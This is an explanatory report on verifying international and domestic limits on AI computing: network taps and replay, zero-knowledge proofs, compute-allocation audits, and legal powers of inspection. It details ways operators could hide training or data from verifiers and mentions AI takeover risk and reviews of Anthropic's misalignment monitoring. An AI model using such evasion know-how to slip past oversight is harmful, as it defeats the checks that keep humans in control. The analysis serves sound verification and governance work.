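A machine controlled by the verifier is the simplest option, but it has to process the operator's secrets. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could plausibly limit hidden signals from a building to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a machine would need about 250 years to send out a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only eight seconds to send a 1,000-byte description of a new training method. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection for the auditing environment than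 for the rest of the site. The stricter protection is feasible because the environment may fill only three server racks.

The verifier may also be unable to build an AI accelerator that it fully trusts. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer can give the inputs to a fast but untrusted accelerator and withhold the recorded output. Without that output to copy, the accelerator has to do the computation to produce a match.

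After a replay confirms which program ran, someone still has to decide whether the rule allows it. This is easy if the agreement lists the permitted programs and models. If operators may run any inference program, they can disguise training code as inference, and no method can classify every possible program correctly.

Judging what a model was used for is harder still. An exact replay does not solve this problem, because a truthful record of a forbidden use would still match the replay. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the records inside the sealed environment, but a reader of the draft objected that a cheating operator could hide violations among the agents' false alarms.

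### Limiting the size of each computation

An operator might be able to prove, without showing anyone its program, that it isn't training a frontier model. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a site's work divides into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of arithmetic. They argue that inference naturally divides this way but frontier training cannot, even if the operator designs a training algorithm to pass the test.

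The argument depends on how much data each kind of work needs. Anyone with a frozen copy of a language model and its software can reproduce an answer from the input text, and a million tokens (words or parts of words) take up only about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much text, and far more computation than producing any single answer.

If the operator divided the training into batches no larger than an ordinary question, every batch would need the current state of the training as an extra input. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and the frozen copy doesn't contain those. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, this state is roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the text. The operator could compress the state, but would have to compress it enormously to pass the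 check.

This test suits replay on the operator's own machine. The verifier compares the hashes from the taps with hashes of what enters and leaves the replay machine, measures how long each computation takes, and learns nothing else about the program. Both sides would still need to trust the device that makes the hashes, or check it as Cankaya describes. So far this is a theoretical argument with a set of proposed procedures, and it would need testing against people who try to design training that passes.

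A verifier could also limit network traffic instead of using replay. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the operator divides the accelerators into small groups, or "pods". Network devices then slow each pod's outside traffic to a rate high enough for inference but too low for frontier training. A router also assigns requests to pods at random, so the operator cannot pass a training computation through them in a planned order.

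Limits on communication are harder to rely on because developers are learning to train with less of it. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second for each rack. Sending one complete update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day at one byte per parameter. But Covenant-72B's developers compressed its updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. If their method worked as well for a trillion-parameter model, and each step took ten seconds, the limit would slow training only about tenfold. Nobody has shown that it would work at that scale, but a treaty meant to last for years would have to allow for the possibility.

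### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the operator would prove that a committed model produced a given answer to a given question. The verifier's machines would never handle the weights, so the two sides might not need a sealed auditing environment. Most existing methods reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, but Cankaya cites a method for image-recognition networks that hides this too.

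The usual objection to proofs is the amount of computing they require. In one small test on tiny models, proving an output token took more than a million times as long as computing it. Sampling makes this overhead more manageable. If the operator reserved 0.1 per cent of its computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could then expect to send about a billion false tokens before being caught, which is only a few gigabytes of hidden data.

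That estimate is too optimistic, because each token depends on all the text before it. If the text is long, proving the whole computation for a token could take thousands of times more computing. The operator could instead prove only the last step, starting from stored intermediate results. But each step also adds new intermediate results, perhaps 30 kilobytes for a large model, and a cheating operator could hide data in these too. A billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes, more than enough for all the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

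The computing needed for such proofs is falling fast, however. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If 100 GPUs out of a fleet of 200,000 produced only such proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. A day without failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests were false. Nearly five million of the fleet's 17 billion requests could still be false, but if all requests were the same size, the false ones would need only about as much computing as 56 GPUs provide.

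In November 2026, Anthropic published a much faster prototype called FlashProve, which it suggests could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its overhead is 70 to 95 times the computing needed for ordinary inference. An operator that reserved 0.1 per cent of its computing for proofs could then prove at least one computation in 95,000, instead of one in a billion. If each false computation could hide 30 kilobytes, a cheat could expect to get about three gigabytes out before being caught.

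An operator can also prove only part of each computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator divides a model's computation into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves a random selection of chunks, along with every chunk that touches the public input or output. This saves work but makes each check less certain. If only one of the other chunks is false and the operator has to prove a tenth of them, the check has a 90 per cent chance of missing the false one.

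A proof is also only as reliable as the software that defines it. Programming mistakes in earlier proof systems allowed people to prove false statements without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses formal verification, which checks software by mathematical proof, to make FlashProve more trustworthy.

### Computations that do not repeat exactly

Rounding complicates both replay and proofs. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it handles together).

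The verifier could accept small differences, but then the operator could hide information in them or use them to conceal extra work. In the small test of zero-knowledge proofs, replacing the chip's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic made the proofs about ten times faster, but the answers then differed slightly from the originals, which left room to hide about 0.3 bits per token. Small differences could also cause Cankaya's three clusters to disagree when nobody had cheated.

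There is strong evidence that inference can be repeated exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on several types of Nvidia GPU without changing the programs' settings. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the work among chips stayed the same. Two cards of the same type, rented from different cloud companies, also gave identical results.

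The one exception was Qwen 3 8B, a model with compressed weights, which gave different results on repeated runs. Some programs for such models cause this by letting parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The differences disappeared when Cankaya switched to another program for the same compressed format, so an agreement could ban the few programs that cause the problem.

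Most of the settings needed for an exact replay rarely change. The batch size changes from moment to moment, but the operator can record it as one extra number for each forward pass. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. Recording the batch size adds almost no overhead, whereas an earlier method that made results independent of it slowed the system by about 20 per cent.

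Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It matched every bit of a full forward pass through a four-billion-parameter model, although most of the tests covered only parts of the model. A verifier might therefore not need the operator's type of chip. The software is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed, and slow replay would reduce the share of the work the verifier can check.

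Rounding can even help the verifier, because a false statement about the hardware or batch size may make the re-run's result differ from the recorded one. But in Cankaya's experiments, batch size made no difference when the GPU read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the results could match even if the batch had included an extra, unreported prompt.

Training is harder to repeat than inference. The reader who doubted the inspector agents also argued that exact replay requires every component, including the communication between chips and the whole data pipeline, to behave identically, and that any software update could break it. After Cankaya described the experiments, the reader accepted that inference is repeatable but not that training is. Each training step also depends on the one before, so a verifier can't check a step from the middle of a run unless the operator saved the state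 at that point.

Saving some of those states would make sampling possible. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company fine-tunes a model for a client and commits to the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers. The client then chooses layers and steps, and a protected part of the company's hardware re-runs them. This works if the client trusts the maker of the protected hardware, but Cankaya doubts that rival countries would trust any commercial chip.

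Storage is another constraint. If a frontier run had 100,000 steps and each state took up 10 terabytes, saving every state would require an exabyte (a million terabytes). The operator would have to save far fewer states and start each replay from the nearest saved one. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose verifying training with zero-knowledge proofs, though they acknowledge that no technical means of verifying training exists yet. Such proofs would be affordable at the frontier only if they added no more than a few per cent to the cost of a run.

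### Missing and expired records

A commitment can't recover a record that the operator has deleted. Cankaya therefore treats a missing record as a failed check. Without this rule, a cheating operator could delete every incriminating record and blame a broken disk. An honest operator's disks can also break, so operators would need to keep more than one copy of each record.

The agreement must also state how long the operator keeps its records. For comparison, a United States rule in force until May 2026 required federal agencies at the highest level of logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. This might be too short for a data centre. If a monitor raised an alarm at the end of the fifth day of a hidden training run, the records of the first two days would be gone. Keeping records longer also lets the verifier check them again with better software, so an operator that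 cheats risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

Storing inference traffic for a long time is probably affordable. If each rack at the example site holds 72 accelerators and sends and receives three megabytes a second, the site would produce about 360 terabytes of traffic a day, or 11 petabytes a month. Storing this would cost little compared with the price of 100,000 accelerators. The real amount could be much larger, because nobody has published a good account of what else passes through these links, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

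### Work outside the tap

The records cover only traffic that passed through a tap. Cankaya's design assumes that each monitored group of accelerators has no other connection to the outside, so inspectors have to check the cabling, and sensors have to detect hidden radio signals. Filters could reduce the further risk of signals sent through the power lines.

Accelerators inside the group exchange far more data with each other than they send to customers. For inference, a group of a few hundred accelerators can be self-contained, so the tap doesn't need to capture this internal traffic. Large training runs need many more accelerators working together, so the verifier would have to put the whole training cluster behind one set of taps or tap the internal network as well. Cankaya expects the internal traffic to be too heavy to record in full and suggests sampling the links at random.

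Accelerators could also do forbidden work alongside the work in the records. The verifier can compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the same time, but ordinary inference often uses less than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, which leaves a lot of capacity for unrecorded work. The operator could store the results of that work in the machines' memory and send them out slowly, hidden in permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that customers' questions can contain almost anything, so replay does little to stop an operator from disguising incoming data as questions.

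Regular memory wipes would limit how much data a machine could accumulate. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it, which the machine can supply in time only if it has kept the data. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its built-in disks would take hours. But in an early test by the engineering firm Amodo, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, probably because disks contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. Keeping disks out of the racks would avoid much of this problem.

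None of these measures applies to a data centre that has no taps because the verifier doesn't know it exists.

### What has been built

Many of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and security teams use network taps to record traffic, and researchers have built fast hashing circuits. The inference experiments, the rounding software and FlashProve are working demonstrations. But nobody appears to have assembled Cankaya's full system, with taps and replay clusters that check each other, and tested it against skilled attackers. One missing part is an "active warden" built from fixed circuits, which would remove messages hidden in the timing and labels of network packets. The most advanced version Cankaya found runs on a programmable switch, which an attacker could reprogram.

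Two pilot projects are closer to a realistic test. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a replay system with network taps on a rack of H200 GPUs. The system uses a method called DiFR, which compares the original and the rerun statistically, so they don't have to match exactly. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when the equipment fails, so the results should be more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

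### Whether to check inference first

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on inference-only verification. *AI 2040*, a policy plan, recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Cankaya also thinks it probably makes sense to start with inference, and would audit finished models until training verification is ready. On 1 December 2026, Lui warned against committing all or most technical and political effort to the inference-only approach. Lui does not consider that approach useless or argue for going straight to training verification.

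Inference is a good practical place to start because its records are small and its computations can be repeated exactly. On the same day as Lui's warning, David (in Somerville) argued that a treaty would be less costly and more likely if such tools were closer to ready.

It is less clear that inference-only checks would slow training enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three targets, of which the verifier should meet at least one: account for more than 95 per cent of a site's computation, wipe memory every few minutes, or use replay to reduce the capacity for hidden communication to below 0.01 per cent. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of them.

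The replay target requires about 30,000 clean checks, which an automated system could make in a day. The target is out of reach because all the traffic that leaves the site must also be explained, which is harder. Much of this traffic has nothing to do with questions and answers, and Cankaya asks how feasible it is to require an explanation for every byte.

Inference can also contribute to training elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the best ones. A monitored site could produce the attempts, which is ordinary inference, and send them to a small hidden cluster that updates the weights. The monitored site's records would all be true, so every replay would match them. To prevent this, the verifier would have to limit how much data leaves the site or examine what the model is used for.

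A strict inference-only rule would also stop harmless training, such as fine-tuning a small model for a hospital. To allow this, states would need separate sites for it, and the verifier would need a way to check the training there.

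## Auditing a company's accounts of its computing

If a rule permits some training, the verifier needs to know how a company divides its chips between training and other work. The company's own records are the obvious source. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing and that outside auditors verify the reports. The aim is "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

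An auditor checking a company's accounts of its computing starts from the company's totals, as a financial auditor does, whereas a replay audit tests whether the records of individual computations are true. The auditor works inside the company with its cooperation, and so has access to code and staff that a rival state would never get, but must rely on the company for much of the evidence.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the computing it can see matches the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other computing out of sight. Both tasks matter even for rules that don't mention computing, such as one that forbids a company to use a new model in its own research for several months. To check compliance with that rule, the auditor would need to know that none of the company's chips were secretly running the model.

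A rule that only delayed large training runs might need less accounting. Lifland argues against relying on a delay alone, because researchers would keep finding better training methods in the meantime. Rivals could steal these improvements during the delay, and companies could apply them all at once when training resumed. Adding a cap on research computing would slow the improvements.

### Logging every job

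Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company logs all its computing work, sorts it into categories and publishes the totals, and an auditor then verifies the result. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. Each log entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
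|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and data; links to jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Answering outside customers | The customer's access key | Model, amount of text, the conversation itself if the company may keep it, and whether it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal access key | The same, plus links to any research jobs the model launched |
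| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, the conversation if the company may keep it, and links to the work being monitored |

The links are there because AI agents can start jobs themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method, the agent might launch 50 experiments overnight. The request itself uses little computing, but the experiments may use a lot, and the auditor can follow the links from the request to find them.

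Some customers' agreements prohibit the company from keeping their conversations. For these customers, the log contains the amount of text but not the text itself. A company could disguise its own research as work for such a customer, so the auditor would also need to check that the customer exists and pays its bills.

### Adding up different chips

A large company may own several generations of Nvidia chips as well as chips from Google and Amazon, and one type can do as much computing in an hour as another does in several. Dean and Larsen therefore convert all chip time to a common unit, such as an hour on an H100.

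The conversion ratio can determine whether a company complies. Suppose a company owns 60,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, each of which does the work of 2.5 H100s. Together they are equivalent to 160,000 H100s. If the company uses 10,000 of the newer chips to make its models more capable, that work takes up 15.6 per cent of the total and breaks a 15 per cent cap. If it counts each newer chip as only two H100s, the share falls to 14.3 per cent, and the company appears to comply.

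Both ratios may be honest, because a chip's advantage can vary with the task. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios. A regulator could go further and set the same ratios for every company, so that none could choose the ones that suit it.

### A day's accounts at the example site

The example site has 100,000 accelerators, which makes 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. The auditor can compare this total with the company's logged hours and estimated idle time. Dean and Larsen count a chip as idle if it is switched off or not in use, including spares, chips under repair and those in new racks not yet in service. The figures below are invented.

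| Entry | Chip-hours in one day |
|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips × 24 hours | 2,400,000 |
| Answering customers | 1,920,000 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 120,000 |
| Internal use of models | 96,000 |
| Idle | 192,000 |
| Unexplained | 72,000 |

The gap is 3 per cent of the site's capacity, equivalent to 3,000 chips running all day. At full theoretical speed, 3,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days. The gap might also have an innocent cause, such as a logging program that crashed or chips that waited for data after their job had officially ended. The auditor would check which chips the missing hours came from. Thousands of small gaps across the site would suggest poor bookkeeping, but 3,000 neighbouring chips missing from the log all day would need an explanation.

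This method cannot detect a single small violation. The average job at the site uses about 214 chip-hours, so one forbidden job of that size would account for less than 1/300 of the gap.

A dishonest company could avoid leaving a gap by reporting the 72,000 hours as idle time. If a busy chip draws 600 watts and an idle one 100, the site would then use 36 megawatt-hours a day more than its accounts implied. That is just under 3 per cent of its electricity, and an auditor with only a single meter for the building might not be able to tell whether the company had misreported the hours, because the auditor can't predict the site's consumption exactly.

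Spot checks would work better. The false entries would make up 27 per cent of the reported idle hours, so the auditor could pick ten reported idle hours at random and check the chips' power readings. If the readings were reliable, this would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one busy chip.

The company would do better to hide the hours among its work for customers, where they would make up only 3.6 per cent of the total. The auditor would then need about 82 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a hidden hour, and each check would take more work than reading a power sensor. The auditor should also select entries in proportion to their chip-hours, because a single false entry could cover a very large number of them.

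### What counts as capabilities research

The auditor must also judge whether the company put each job in the right category. Dean and Larsen count work as "capabilities" if it helps at all to make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. The category includes training stronger models, producing or filtering training data, experiments on algorithms, and any internal use of models for these purposes. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define the boundary precisely.

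Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Limiting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The limit should still do so when companies change or redescribe their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

The simplest definition that passes all three tests counts everything an AI company does as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use the rest of their computing to improve safety and to serve customers, which spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. They would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they consider activities that need little computing negligible.

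Some ordinary projects would be difficult to sort. Suppose one team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably, which could make it safer but also more useful for research. A second team makes the model cheaper to run for customers, which also makes the company's own research agents cheaper. A third team tests whether a model can design weapons, and the results help engineers decide what to train next. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, the first two projects clearly count as capabilities research, and the third might. The definition is hard to evade, but it also counts work that a regulator may want to encourage against a company's allowance.

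The category of computing matters more once there is a limit. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with two allocations, one without pacing and one that moves computing away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | About 1% |
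| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If all the "other research" were really capabilities research, the true share of capabilities work without pacing would be 70 per cent instead of the reported 66, a small error. With pacing, it would be 31 per cent instead of 20, so the company would be doing over 50 per cent more capabilities work than it reported. A company therefore has more to gain from relabelling its research under pacing, when the label matters most.

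A company can also get training data from its customers. It can train on their conversations, as in the second row of the table, or buy data that a customer produced using the company's own model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, would have companies agree not to do either.

AI Futures Project also suggests a way to avoid judging each safety project. Companies would have to publish the results of all their safety research and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the computing and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods because publication would reveal them, and this would make the safety work less useful. The proposal therefore starts by requiring companies to devote about 5 per cent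 of their computing to safety research, which is low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities research. Auditors could allow more secrecy in particular cases, and the requirement would rise to perhaps 25 per cent if this worked.

Even honest safety research would make models somewhat more capable. AI Futures Project considers a company that uses 70 per cent of its computing for customers, 25 per cent for published safety research and 5 per cent for capabilities research. It assumes that the safety research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent of computing spent directly on them, so the total contribution would be twice what the company's accounts suggest.

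### Publishing the totals

Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks. It would give the allocation of computing, the method behind it, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each used.

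If a tenth of the computing in that category belonged to mislabelled projects, 30 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 per cent for one disclosure, but close to 100 per cent after six months of disclosures. Someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from its description, which the company writes.

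Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their accounts through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They expect executives to check the accounts more carefully as a result, because a chief executive who signs a disclosure will want to be sure it is true. They also warn that executives might still lie, that staff might conspire without the executives' knowledge, or that a company might arrange its work to produce good figures without lying outright.

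### How much error would remain

Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown, but they estimated this figure by reasoning rather than from a trial. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any particular detail.

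Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the rule. If it is a share of all the company's computing, a company could report that it was just within a 15 per cent cap while using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows. That would weaken the slowdown without ending it. The 6 per cent would be a more serious problem under a ban on all training. At the example site, it amounts to 6,000 accelerators. If these were H100s running at full theoretical speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days.

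Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to establish a more durable policy. An error that let companies exceed the cap would shorten the delay.

To reduce the error, an auditor needs evidence not written by the company. Which evidence is most useful depends on how the company might cheat.

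| False account | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The company leaves chips out of its inventory | Purchase and delivery records, a physical count |
| It reports busy chips as idle | Power readings from chips chosen at random |
| It logs training as work for customers | Bills, network traffic, a re-run of sampled jobs |
| It uses another company's chips | Cloud contracts, payments, interviews with staff |
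| It calls capabilities research something else | Code, results, interviews with researchers |

Small errors add up differently for honest and dishonest companies. Suppose four parts of the accounts can each be wrong by 1.5 per cent of total computing. An honest company's mistakes will partly cancel out, typically leaving a combined error of about 3 per cent if they are independent. A dishonest company will push all four in the same direction and gain the full 6 per cent. An error rate measured in a trial with a cooperative company would therefore understate the error to expect from a company under a binding cap.

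The last row of the table is the hardest to improve, because a disagreement about what research is for cannot be resolved with better instruments. AI Futures Project suggests giving auditors the same kind of access as privileged employees. It adds that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough on its own if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

### Levels of assurance

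*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. It includes computing allocation among the confidential information that auditors should see, along with training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

Brundage and colleagues' scale has four levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The fourth, the audit with short-notice visits mentioned earlier, would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judge the third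 and fourth not yet feasible.

An auditor who only checked a company's log for consistency would be near the bottom of this scale, whereas enforcing a cap on an unwilling company requires an audit closer to the top. This is compatible with Dean and Larsen's estimate, because limiting deception to 6 per cent of computing is easier than ruling out serious deception about all of a company's safety and security. But the need for such a demanding audit is a reason to treat the 6 per cent as a target for now.

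The auditor's independence matters as much as its access. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also propose a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold, because AI systems change quickly. An audit of a company's computing might lapse, for example, when the company opens a new data centre.

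### What outside reviewers learned from unpublished material

Two recent reviews show how much access can matter. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined parts of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The reviews concerned the company's claims about risk, not its chip-hours, but the reviewers, like auditors of computing, had to judge a company's account of itself.

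The first, from October, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

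Jurkovic and colleagues had little access themselves. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not discover anything the company had also left out of it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and was done on better terms. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning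 threshold for this kind of risk.

An auditor of computing accounts would need at least the second set of terms. If a company can delete the mention of an unexplained gap from the auditor's report, and the auditor can't disclose the deletion, readers can't tell a clean report from an edited one.

Some of this may soon be tested in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures like these. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it.

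### What the law lets an authority demand

Current law gives authorities some power to obtain records, but neither of the two best-known AI laws requires a full account of a company's chip-hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing used to train each model, the training time and the energy consumed. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026.

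These powers concern particular models, and the Act does not generally apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore find out how much computing went into a released model, but it has no clear right to know about abandoned experiments, idle chips or the share of a company's computing that goes to research. An auditor would need all three to balance the accounts.

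California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The law does not require an outside audit or give the state a standing right to examine a company's logs, although the attorney general could seek records in an investigation or a lawsuit.

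Dean and Larsen would start by putting the computing disclosures into the framework that SB 53 already requires. The law forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that promised accurate disclosures and then falsified them could therefore be liable.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. If a chip-hour is worth $2, the 72,000 chip-hours missing each day at the example site are worth $144,000, so a company would gain more than the maximum penalty in about a week and about $10 million in ten weeks. By the formula used earlier, the chance of being caught over those ten weeks would have to exceed 91 per cent to deter the company if the state treated the whole deception as one violation, or 67 per cent if it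 counted each of the five fortnightly disclosures separately. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as a company's financial reports or a regulation written for the purpose.

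## Carrying out an inspection of a data centre

An authority that can demand a company's records cannot necessarily enter its buildings. A state consents to international inspections when it joins a treaty, but most large data centres belong to companies, so national law must also require those companies to admit inspectors.

### The right to enter

The two permissions can conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give inspectors as much access as it can, but allows for constitutional limits on searches. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted on warrants. If an owner refuses entry, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, and for a challenge inspection it needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to suspect a violation. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national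 security.

If the United States treated AI inspections like workplace safety inspections, random visits would be easier to arrange than visits after an alarm. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a judge can issue an administrative warrant based on a neutral plan for choosing sites, without evidence against the particular business. A random draw could be such a plan. Probable cause requires evidence about the site itself, and a single monitor alarm at the example site has only a 0.3 per cent chance of being right. One failed audit raises that to 23 per cent, and a second raises it to about 97 per cent if the two audits err independently. Courts put no percentage on probable cause, but two failed audits would give a verifier a far better case than an alarm alone.

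No federal law appears to give officials a general right to enter a data centre and check what its AI chips are doing. An operator could consent to inspections in advance, for example as a condition of a licence or of buying the chips. That would avoid an argument about warrants on the day of the visit.

The rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act include no power to enter a building. A 2019 EU regulation requires member states to let their product-safety authorities enter business premises, and this power also applies to AI systems on the market. It exists to enforce product rules, so it would be an awkward basis for checking a limit on training.

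EU competition law is a closer model. Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms overnight, and the national police help if the company resists. A company can be fined up to 1 per cent of its turnover for refusing an inspection or breaking a seal, compared with up to 10 per cent for taking part in a cartel.

An AI agreement should probably not copy that difference. If inspectors would detect 90 per cent of violations, as assumed earlier, a guilty operator would do better to refuse the inspection whenever the penalty for refusal was less than 90 per cent of the penalty for the violation. The simplest remedy is to make the two penalties equal.

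### Notice, quotas and managed access

The chemical and nuclear treaties specify how much warning the host gets, how often inspectors may come and what the host may hide. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, did the same. The table gives the treaties' main provisions. Schedule 2 chemicals are dangerous substances that also have some industrial uses.

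| Kind of inspection | Notice | Yearly limit | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors reach the border, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site | None | The host may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose only some of the rooms |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours | Two per plant | Limits agreed in advance for each plant |
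| IAEA, routine inspection | 24 hours for the most sensitive materials, a week for others; some visits unannounced | A number of inspector-days | Inspectors go only to agreed points |
| IAEA, visit under the Additional Protocol, which widens its access | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site | None | Managed access for commercial and security secrets |
| New START | 32 hours before inspectors reach the country; they name the site after arriving | 18 for each side | The host may put covers over warheads |

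The full delay before a challenge inspection could be five days. This matters most for checking work in progress, because an operator can stop a forbidden job as soon as it hears that inspectors are coming. The delay has little effect on a hardware count, which stays the same unless someone moves the chips.

A treaty could therefore require the operator to keep its records and leave its hardware in place from the moment it receives notice of an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, which gives the host 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival at the border to start recording the vehicles that leave a site. The monitors would also keep running. If 1,000 accelerators stopped showing activity an hour after the notice, the inspectors could examine those first.

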